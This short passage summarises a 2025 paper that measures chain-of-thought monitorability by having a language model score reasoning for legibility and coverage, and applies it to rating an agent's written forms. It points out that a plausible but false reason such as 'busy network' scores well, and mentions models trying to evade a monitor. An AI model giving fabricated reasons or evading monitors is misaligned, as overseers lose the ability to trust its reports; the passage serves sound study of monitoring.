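Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, have a language model rate a chain of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). A firm could rate its forms in the same way without rerunning the agent, and low coverage would show that a form was missing a step. High coverage would not show that the reasons were real, since "busy network" would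 score well on both. Emmons and colleagues therefore recommend their measure to supplement, not replace, tests against models trying to evade a monitor.
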